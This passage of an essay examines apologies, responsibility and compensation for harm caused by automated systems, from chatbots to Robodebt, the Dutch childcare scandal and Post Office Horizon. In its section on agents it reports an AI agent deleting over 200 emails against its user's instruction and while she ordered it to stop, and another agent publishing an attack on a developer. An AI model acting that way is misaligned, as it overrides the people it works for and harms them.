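The chatbot has at most four of the twelve features, and the official could have all of them. The spokesperson is harder to score. He is like a court clerk reading out a verdict, which counts because a judge has reached it. However well he reads the company's statement, it is not an apology unless someone with authority there has decided to admit fault.

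The official may be unable to express unconditional regret. If she believes that the model has helped thousands of claimants, and that she would approve it again with the same information, she cannot honestly say she regrets approving it. But she may well regret letting it stop payments without a human check. An apology for the missing check would be narrower than one for "everything that went wrong", and the claimant would have better reason to believe it. The official also has no standing to apologise for the engineers who let the model match people by name.

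### The case against chatbot apologies

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise at all, and that their most elaborate efforts are still rote apologies.

Part of the argument concerns the word "I". A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" works out who is speaking and does not conclude that he is angry himself. A chatbot, on their account, produces first-person sentences because its training text is full of them, and echoing other people's sentences does not give it beliefs about itself. They grant for the sake of argument that chatbots have enough beliefs about the world to make assertions. Chatbots could still not apologise, because the content of an apology is that *I* did this and *I* was wrong.

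They also doubt that a chatbot can commit itself to reform. Accepting an apology presupposes that the other party can decide to act differently, but many chatbots lose the whole conversation when the user closes the window. Even if a chatbot does better next time, this does not show that its earlier apology expressed a decision. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

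AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT apologising, in a new conversation, for advice it had never given about hiring a giraffe. When told that it had recommended planting radishes too late, it explained the reasoning behind this imaginary advice and promised to do better. The claimant could probably have got a similar apology for losing her pension even if she had never had one.

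One might reply that users can pretend a chatbot is telling them something. The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks people do this when they treat its output as testimony, and Magnus and colleagues accept that such pretence can be useful. They compare it to finding a star by looking up from Orion's belt. Nobody has to believe there is a hunter in the sky, because the fiction still directs people to a real star. Similarly, a user who reads the output as a claim about train times can still catch a train.

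A user who pretends that a chatbot has apologised learns only about an imaginary chatbot with imaginary remorse. This is like a child's game in which the sofa is a fire engine, where the point is the fiction itself. Magnus and colleagues allow for an exception. Users could learn something about what had happened from a system's apologies if it apologised more strongly for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

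### Agents with a memory

Magnus and colleagues quote conversations from 2023 and 2024. Some AI agents now keep notes between sessions and work through long plans, which makes several of these premises harder to defend.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she agreed. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) explains that the inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise the earlier conversation to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent deleted more than 200 emails while she typed orders to stop. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it afterwards acknowledged that it had broken her rule, wrote "I'm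 sorry. It won't happen again," and recorded a new rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting.

This is a better apology than the one about the radishes. The agent had deleted the emails, so "I" referred to the right thing, and the new rule could affect what it did next. But the promise was only as reliable as the software, which had already lost one instruction. If Yue had erased the memory or switched to another model, nothing would have been left to keep the promise.

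Another OpenClaw agent apologised that month with less effect. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code for the software library Matplotlib, and later backed down and apologised. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the agent still seemed to be "running riot" across other projects. The Longterm Wiki's summary of Shambaugh's account says the operator had not reviewed the attack and left the agent running for six days after it appeared. The operator could have backed up the apology by switching the agent off.

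*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether agents act on their apologies. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each of 8,640 games, two copies of the same model were told how the previous round had ended. Each could send an apology, saw what the other had sent and then chose its next move.

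GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. When they had defected against a cooperative partner and apologised, they cooperated next time in 96% and 99% of games respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 73% of such games, compared with 41% when it had not apologised. Mistral Large 3 cooperated in only 48% after apologising. It also apologised nearly every time its partner had exploited it, but then cooperated in only about a fifth of those games. After both players had defected, it was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (49% of games) than if it had not (94%).

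The agents chose when to apologise, so these figures do not show that apologising changed anyone's behaviour. Each game also ended after one further move, which left little time to demonstrate reform. But the figures do show that the charge of apologising indiscriminately is much truer of some models than of others.

It still fits many models in conversation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models do when a user disputes a claim. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges, 33.1% to medium ones and 42.4% to strong ones, but did not revise their claims correspondingly more often. When Grok 4.1 apologised, it kept its claim more than 85% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its claim more often.

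So the premise about memory no longer holds in general, and the premise about reform is now weaker. An agent that reliably acts on its apologies gives users real information, which is the exception that Magnus and colleagues allowed for. The argument from the first person is also less secure, since an agent with a log can distinguish its own actions from other people's, though this falls far short of remorse. But memory and planning do not give an agent the standing to accept blame. If it kept every promise for ten years, Yue would have good reason to rely on it, as she might rely on a well-maintained lift, but if it failed she still could not hold it accountable, as she could the people who chose to give it access to her inbox.

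### Apologies that hide the people responsible

Kureha objects to robot apologies because an apology acknowledges responsibility, which robots cannot yet bear. A robot's apology therefore encourages listeners to put responsibility in the wrong place, and the developers then have less reason to improve the machine. In Kureha's example from paediatric care, a robot hurts a child, apologises and promises to be more careful. The child may trust it again although no one has repaired it.

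When users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hate speech in 2016, the company itself apologised and admitted that it had not tested Tay well enough against that kind of abuse.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. An image from 28 December showed two young girls. A user asked Grok for a heartfelt apology, and it wrote that it deeply regretted the incident and that xAI was reviewing the matter.

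Reuters, CNBC, Newsweek and other outlets reported this text as an apology or an admission. NewsNation's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentioned that a user had asked for it, but Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticises most reports for leaving this out. When another user asked for a "defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was just pixels and that anyone upset should log off. It is hard to see why the first text would count as a statement by xAI and the second would not.

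xAI had admitted nothing. According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, it answered Reuters's questions with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Techdirt cites a count by *Wired* that found, several days after the supposed apology, that Grok had produced at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes. The more important announcement came in mid-January, when xAI said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. For about two weeks before that announcement, readers of the headlines could have believed that someone had taken responsibility.

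Kureha thinks robots may sometimes apologise. An android called Erica says "I'm sorry, I didn't hear what you said" when its speech recognition fails, and he sees little harm in that because nobody behind it has done anything seriously wrong. People also apologise for things that are not their fault, and some agencies in Japan even hire out staff to apologise for their clients, so Kureha thinks it would be unfair to hold robots to a stricter rule. He would judge each case by how serious the wrong was and how far listeners are likely to blame the machine.

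The comparison with hired apologisers seems to support the opposing view. A victim who learned that a stranger had been paid to apologise to her would rightly feel that the person who harmed her had not apologised. But the test of seriousness is sensible. The agency's chatbot can apologise for misreading a reference number, but if it apologises for stopping someone's income, it should at least name the official who will answer for that.

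Most adults may be harder to mislead than Kureha fears. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people how far chatbots control and are responsible for what they do. The average answer was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and about three in ten comments pointed to the people behind the software. However, Kureha cites studies in which people did assign some responsibility to robots, and professional journalists wrote the Grok headlines. People may also react differently to a machine that has just apologised to them than their questionnaire answers suggest.

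### What experiments on apologies measure

Researchers have tested machine apologies since about 2010. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field and identifies twelve components of an effective apology. The list overlaps with Smith's but is more practical. For example, it includes a request for forgiveness and "demonstration", which means doing what the apology promised. Early results were mixed. In a 2017 study, an apology made people like a robot again but did much less to restore their belief in its intelligence.

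The experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry", the explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and the empathic one described the error's effect on the user. Participants read about a wrong booking time, an invented academic reference and a careers suggestion that assumed a woman would prefer nursing or teaching, and chose one apology from each pair they were shown.

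Over 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and put rote apologies last (p < 0.001 for each comparison). For the sexist careers suggestion, however, they preferred the empathic apology (p = 0.001), partly because an explanation that mentioned biased training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented reference, no preference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the benefits agency explained its mistake by saying "the model matched your name", that could also sound like an excuse.

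Participants imagined themselves in someone else's place, and in every version the chatbot corrected its mistake and the user thanked it. The study therefore measured which wording people liked after a small problem had already been solved.

Outside the laboratory, apologies may not calm people. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that the odds of a hostile message were 1.94 times as high after a chatbot had apologised. Hostile messages were rare, and a bad answer could easily have caused both the apology and the anger. The relationship also reversed in an analysis that did not compare messages within the same conversation. The study gives little sign that apologies soothe people, but it would be rash to conclude that they provoke them.

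How often a robot fails seems to matter more than what it says afterwards. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that used a simpler form of repair. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

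Almost all this research measures trust, which Harland and colleagues define as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to behave well. Restoring a relationship takes more than trust, including an admission of fault that the victim can accept or refuse. Kureha noted in 2023 that experiments had shown that robot apologies could restore trust, but none had yet shown that they led to forgiveness.

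Forgiveness and trust can each exist without the other. The claimant might forgive the manager after an honest letter and still want a human to check the model's next decision about her. Or she might trust the repaired model completely after reading a convincing audit and remain angry with the manager.

An apology designed to restore trust may also be untrue. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a finding that humanlike agents regain more trust by blaming themselves, while machinelike ones regain more by blaming something external. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors worked best. A company could use such results to choose the explanation that restores the most trust in its product, without asking who was at fault. That might keep its customers, but it would not honestly tell an injured customer what the company had done.

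### When a minister or chief executive apologises

Microsoft could apologise for Tay even though none of its employees wrote the offensive posts. Kureha thinks that when it is unclear which individuals are to blame, the organisation should accept responsibility before anyone holds the machine responsible. A group agent of the kind Pettit and List describe has policies it can regret and change, even though only its members can feel guilty.

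The head of an organisation can apologise for its wrongs without having taken part in them. In 2008 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologised to Indigenous people whom earlier governments had taken from their families as children. Rudd had not made the removal policies, but he led the government that had inherited responsibility for them, and he could commit it to acting differently. Similarly, a minister who took office after the agency bought its model has the standing to apologise for the agency, though not to express personal guilt. If she had approved the purchase herself, an apology in the government's name alone would conceal her part in it.

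It is less obvious what the minister could apologise for if no official decided to stop the claimant's payments. "We decided wrongly about your claim" would be slightly false. But officials did decide to let a model stop payments, not to require a human check, and to give the helpline no power to correct mistakes. The minister can apologise for any of those choices that was wrong, which would tell the claimant more accurately what happened than an apology for a "computer error" would.

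Sometimes there may be nothing wrong with those choices. If the agency tested the model properly and no one could have anticipated the false match, an admission of blame would be untrue. The minister could still honestly say that she regrets what happened, describe the precautions and promise to learn from the case. This falls short of a full apology, but it is roughly what Kiener's strict answerability requires.

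"We are sorry this happened" is sometimes the right thing to say, and a helpline operator can say it sincerely, as a friend can. It is inadequate when the speaker's organisation did something wrong, because it expresses sympathy instead of admitting fault. "We are sorry if anyone was affected" is worse, since it casts doubt on a harm that the organisation can confirm from its own records. Kureha calls such statements non-apology apologies and thinks they obscure responsibility and damage trust.

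Organisations often prefer these phrases because they fear that an admission will lose them a lawsuit. This fear is less justified than they may suppose. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not by itself an admission of negligence. In British Columbia, where Jake Moffatt brought his case against Air Canada, the Apology Act of the same year protects even an apology that admits fault. Many American states offer less protection, covering a doctor's expression of sympathy but not an admission of fault.

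This protection can make an apology seem less sincere, because it removes the legal risk of apologising. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who found that people regard an apology as more sincere if the speaker gives something up to make it. An organisation can make up for the missing risk by making another sacrifice, such as paying what it owes without waiting for a court order. The Dutch government went further when it resigned in January 2021 over its childcare benefits scandal, although a minister's departure can remove the person best placed to carry out the promised reforms.

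The agency may also not know for weeks whether anyone was at fault. It can tell the claimant at once that it regrets her situation, that it is investigating and who will write to her with the result. If the investigation finds negligence, that person owes her an apology that admits it. If it finds none, the agency may still have to apologise because nobody looked at her file after she first phoned to say that something was wrong.

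## Compensation, correction and harm that cannot be repaired

Even if the official's letter of apology is sincere, the claimant still owes her rent when it arrives. By then she has gone eleven weeks without her benefit and has borrowed from her sister. Her landlord has begun eviction proceedings, and the agency has told the local council that she may have hidden earnings.

### What repair includes

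The agency can reverse the decision, restarting her payments and sending her the eleven weeks it withheld. It can compensate her for losses that the arrears do not cover, such as interest on the loan and the landlord's legal costs. It can restore her standing by telling the council that the earnings were never hers. And it can change its practice so that a shared name no longer stops anyone's payments.

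In *Moral Repair* (2006), the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker starts from people's trust that others will keep to shared standards. A wrong damages that trust and the victim's hope that it was reasonable. To repair the damage, people have to hold the wrongdoer responsible, acknowledge the harm and reaffirm the standard he broke. If he has disappeared or refuses to take part, the community should do what it can without him, beginning by believing the victim. Walker calls a community's failure to do this "normative abandonment", which can hurt as much as the original wrong.

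Linda Radzik's *Making Amends* (2009) focuses on the wrongdoer, who has to earn back his standing as someone others can trust. He does this by changing himself, communicating respectfully with the victim and repairing the harm. Radzik rejects the idea that making amends is simply paying off a debt, because a rich uncle could pay a man's debts but could not become trustworthy for him.

Compensation is the easiest part of repair to hand to someone else. An insurer or the treasury can pay the claimant without having been involved in her case. A tribunal with the authority to reverse the decision can do so even though it wasn't at fault. A regulator can force the agency to change its practice, but the claimant would have more reason to trust an agency that changed voluntarily.

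Outsiders have more trouble restoring her standing. A tribunal can declare that she hid nothing, and Walker would count that as real support from the community. But until the agency withdraws its accusation, she cannot tell whether its staff still think she is a cheat.

Walker and Radzik both write about wrongdoing, but most of the repair is still needed even if the false match was a pure accident. The agency still has eleven weeks of her money, and the council still has a false report about her.

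### Four public cases

Governments have had to attempt this kind of repair for thousands of people at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. The tax records gave annual totals, so the system divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

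The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error. It chose some applications for checks with a machine learning model that used foreign nationality as a risk factor. But human investigators targeted whole groups of parents, and officials and judges upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

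Bugs in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran those branches pay the difference, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire. Care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

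The current Australian figures below come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Most of the Dutch figures come from the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), and the total paid comes from the government's answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The British payment figures come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), and the closing date for claims comes from Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026).

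| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Post Office Horizon | Arkansas home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fixed formula | Mostly human decisions; a learning model chose some files for checks | Accounting software with bugs | Fixed scoring rules |
| People harmed | About 433,000 accused of unlawful debts | 43,753 recognised parents, and their children | More than 900 convicted; over 13,300 people paid so far | Probably several thousand |
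| Who explained | A Royal Commission, in 2023 | A parliamentary inquiry, in 2020; later, case handlers to each parent | The High Court, in 2019, and a public inquiry | Witnesses in court |
| Who apologised | The prime minister, in 2020; the House of Representatives, in 2023 | The prime minister, in 2021; later, case handlers | The Post Office and Fujitsu | No known formal apology |
| What was paid | About A$112m in 2022 and A$475m more approved in 2026, besides refunded debts | More than €1.7bn by the end of 2025 | About £1,666m by July 2026, including £387m through the schemes for convictions | No general compensation |
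| How long it took | Began in 2015; individually assessed payments start in mid-2028 | Harm dates from the 2000s; government aims to finish paying by the end of 2027 | Prosecutions from about 2000; claims close in summer 2027 | Began in 2016; a court struck the rule down in 2018 |

Only the Dutch case involved a machine-learning system, and that system did not set the repayment rule that ruined families. The other three cases used ordinary software that a competent person could have explained.

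In each case somebody could have answered much earlier. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that income averaging did not fit the law. Fujitsu staff knew about bugs in Horizon while helpline workers were telling subpostmasters that nobody else had a problem. In Arkansas, the nurses who visited people at home could not explain the cuts, but witnesses in court could. Their evidence exposed coding errors, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. A Dutch official checking a file did not know why the model had selected it, but whoever then demanded the money back could have given a reason for the demand.

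These cases are therefore much better evidence of accountability sinks and the problem of many hands than of Matthias's claim that learning machines leave nobody responsible, which they support only weakly. People also went a long time without an answer even though the technology was simple, which is a reason to worry about systems that are harder to explain.

### Paying quickly and paying correctly

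The Dutch operation comes closest to covering every part of repair. A personal case handler listens to each parent's story, explains what happened in each year and, if the state wronged the parent, apologises on its behalf. The state has also taken over many parents' debts, and local councils help with housing, work and health. By the end of 2025 the state had paid 115,368 children up to €10,000 each, depending on their age.

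A parent's compensation includes the amount she wrongly lost, another 25% of that amount, and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted. If she lost €10,000 and the problem lasted four years, the total is €16,500 (€10,000 + €2,500 + €4,000), so she receives the legal minimum of €30,000 instead. About 60% of recognised parents have received exactly that minimum.

A high minimum payment spares parents from proving every loss, but it also makes it expensive to misjudge who qualifies. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported, citing seven sources close to the assessments, that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

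The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, disputes this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. She writes that the old mailing records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Settling the matter would require repeating every assessment, and she refuses to put parents through that. Her refusal is easier to defend than her confidence that the newspaper is wrong, because she cannot show that the number is much lower if nobody can check it.

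Parents with larger losses can claim further compensation. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and Palmen expects about 26,000 in total. She estimated that the committee originally responsible would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved its waiting cases to two faster routes. One of them, a foundation, was settling about 300 cases a month in September. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that month that the foundation needed to settle at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027.

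A parent whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but she then has to show that the benefits affair caused each loss. That is a lot to ask of someone whose marriage, business and health all failed in the same few years, since each failure may have contributed to the others. The standard amounts are less exact, but they do not require this proof.

Redress in Britain has also been slow. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes an adversarial process that prolonged the suffering of people whom the Post Office had already disbelieved. By June 2026, the government had spent £126.1 million on legal costs to run the schemes (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026). In the closed scheme for people whose convictions the courts had overturned, those costs equalled 26% of the redress. The state has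 to do some checking when it pays out this much money, but Walker's idea of abandonment fits a former subpostmaster who has to prove her honesty again.

### Three ways to pay for a missed cancer

Governments set up these schemes after the scandals became public. Someone who suffers an isolated injury usually has to rely on ordinary law, and what she must prove depends on the type of liability.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. A diagnostic system, which has a better record than he does, classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he accepts its answer and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay.

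Suppose the patient leaves a widow. Under fault liability, she has to prove that someone owed her husband a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused his death. The radiologist owed him a duty, but if competent radiologists normally defer to this system because it is more accurate than they are, he was probably not careless. She could claim that the hospital chose the system badly or that the developer tested it badly, but they would hold most of the evidence. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care, she gets no compensation.

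Under strict product liability, she sues the manufacturer and has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his death, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. That is much harder to judge for a system that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time than for a kettle that explodes. If nobody could reasonably expect better, a single wrong answer may not prove a defect. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the system often missed this type of tumour and that a well-designed one would not.

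With a no-fault fund, she only has to show that he died of a cancer the system had classified as benign, and that earlier treatment would probably have saved him. The cost can be modest when many people share it. If the system reads a million scans a year and its errors seriously harm 100 patients, with an average loss of €300,000, a levy of €30 a scan would cover their losses, though not the cost of running the fund. However, a flat levy gives the manufacturer no reason to reduce the system's errors. The fund could charge more for systems with worse records, or recover its money from anyone who had been careless.

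Lang and colleagues worry that treating such deaths as nobody's fault would leave victims with no moral right to restitution. They propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and technology companies should voluntarily share responsibility, even for harms they are not strictly to blame for. But a legislature can give the widow a right to payment whether or not anyone volunteers. Their proposal would be more useful for what a fund cannot provide, such as a radiologist willing to meet her and explain why he changed his mind.

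### What has changed in the law

The EU has made strict liability easier to use against software companies. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after sale if the defect arises from an update or continued learning that the manufacturer still controls. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones.

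The directive also helps the widow prove her claim. If she can present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she can show that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The directive also addresses part of the problem of many hands, because the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the radiologist's decision contributed to the death.

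A manufacturer may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Matthias worries about roughly this kind of unforeseeable failure. The directive also covers individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the benefit claimant could not use it to recover her missing payments.

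In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault claims over AI therefore still depend largely on national law.

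California has taken a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the kind of argument the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making about its chatbot. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it, so they are not automatically liable.

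### Vaccine injuries and payment without a wrongdoer

For decades, governments have compensated people whom nobody wronged. Vaccines very occasionally cause serious injuries even when the manufacturer, the doctor and the health authority have all done their jobs properly. The injured person took a risk by having a vaccine that also protected her neighbours, so it seems fair for them to share the cost.

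The United States created its National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose pays for it. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. The parents do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the dose was defective.

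The programme has paid out more than $5 billion. About 60% of its awards were negotiated settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine had caused the injury. The programme can therefore compensate people without establishing what caused their injuries or whether anyone was at fault.

No-fault schemes can still be slow and harsh. Claimants need expert evidence for injuries outside the American table, and claims can take years. Britain's scheme has traditionally paid a single fixed sum to people it assesses as at least 60% disabled, and nothing to anyone else.

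A vaccine injury compensation scheme would be a reasonable model for the widow if everyone involved had taken care, but it would have been a bad one for the subpostmasters. Money from a no-fault fund implies that the recipient was unlucky, whereas the Post Office had accused honest people of theft and taken them to court. They needed the courts or Parliament to quash their convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that did so for hundreds of them.

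### Harm that nobody can undo

A harm is irreparable if nothing can put the victim back where she would have been or give her a substitute she could reasonably accept. Courts use a similar idea when deciding whether to stop a practice before a case is over. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected several people from the home-care algorithm. They had told the court about going without food and staying in soiled clothes because nobody was there to help. Later payment could not have given them the care they missed.

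Death is the clearest example. The inquiry into Horizon reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Compensation after a death has to go to someone else. The Dutch scheme for relatives of parents who have died covers 541 applicants and 1,162 surviving relatives, and its staff have often struggled to establish who is legally entitled to the money. The relatives may have suffered greatly, but paying them does not repair the harm to the person who died.

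Lost years are also irreparable, though their effects may be treatable. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes the daughters of Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, parents caught up in the Dutch affair. The girls, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. The state can pay for therapy or a larger house, but it cannot give the family those years together. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to another affected parent's children. Members of parliament asked the government about the ruling the following week (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

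Sometimes harm would be easy to repair if anyone knew who had suffered it. Suppose an audit shows that a hiring model wrongly rejected about 2% of 50,000 applicants. The company owes something to roughly 1,000 people but does not know which ones. It can review all the applications again if it kept them. Otherwise, because the applications were deleted, it can only contact everyone it can still reach or spend what it owes on something that benefits applicants in general.

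Even known victims can miss out on compensation. Only people who registered for the new Robodebt settlement can receive money from it, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned them. About 125,000 registered, according to The New Daily (2026), although hundreds of thousands had been wrongly accused under the scheme. Not all of them were eligible, and some may have been content with a refund. Others may have ignored another official message about a debt.

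In other cases no one can tell whether there was an error. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Reviewing the application will not settle the question, because the loan was never made. The bank could lend to a random sample of people whom its model would refuse and see how many repay. That would give it an error rate and a reason to change the model, but it still would not know whether it had wrongly refused this applicant.

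Better records can make some of these harms repairable, but they cannot bring back the dead or return a childhood. People can still acknowledge what happened to those victims, remember it publicly and prevent it from happening again. In Utrecht, the artist JanIsDeMan and young people from affected families painted a mural about the benefits affair and deliberately left it unfinished. A mural does not commit anyone to do anything, but the young people decided its message, and victims seldom have that control over a government apology.

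Reform helps future claimants most, but it can also matter to past victims because it shows that the institution believed them. The British government's online dashboard, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (Cabinet Office, 2026), tracks the inquiry's recommendations, so subpostmasters can at least see which promises the government has kept.

Acknowledgement also requires finding out what happened. The Dutch government had promised to review the files of all affected children whom the authorities had removed from their homes. EenVandaag reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. A child could learn from a review whether the debt was the reason she had to leave, although it could not return the lost years either.

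### Money without acknowledgement

A payment without acknowledgement still repairs some of the harm. It can clear a debt, replace a car or stop an eviction, and a victim with urgent bills may sensibly want the money first. It would be cruel to delay her payment until the agency had worded its acknowledgement.

But she may need to know what happened before she can tell whether the sum is fair. Australia settled the first Robodebt class action for about A$112 million without admitting liability. The Royal Commission then found out how much officials had known, which, SBS notes, the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. Without that explanation, the victims had probably settled for much less than they could have received. Their lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 for each person who registered.

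Acknowledgement can also bring victims forward, because someone who has spent years believing that the missing money was her own mistake will not claim compensation for a software bug. The Post Office's main compensation scheme received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and 12,192 afterwards. Many of the later claims followed a television drama in January 2024 that made the scandal famous. Publicity was not the only reason, since the government also introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 that year.

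An institution can also get used to paying. Dutch authorities owe parents a penalty when they decide a compensation claim too late, which is meant to speed up decisions. Parents received some extra money but kept waiting, and in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive.

An organisation can acknowledge harm without paying for it. Fujitsu's European head apologised to British MPs in January 2024 and accepted that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to the redress. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Officials can also acknowledge harm but blame someone else for it. Announcing the new settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's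 attorney-general, Rowland, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". She told victims plainly that they were wronged, but said less about the department that sent the letters and still pays many of them benefits.

If the benefits agency sent the claimant the arrears and €2,000 without a word, she could pay her landlord and her sister. But she would not know whether the council still held the report that she had hidden earnings, or whether the model would confuse her with the same person again next year.

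## Whom people blame and what they want after an automated mistake

Suppose the agency pays the claimant's arrears, withdraws its report to the council and explains how the false match happened. She may still be angry enough to want somebody punished, though nobody deserves punishment if no one could have foreseen the match.

### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher describes a "retribution gap", which opens when people want to punish someone for a harm but can find nobody who deserves it. He argues that people readily see an agent behind events and will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley also suggest that people base punishment more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. Danaher expects that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will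 look for someone to punish. Adapting arguments by Matthias and Sparrow, he concludes that often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve punishment in proportion to the harm.

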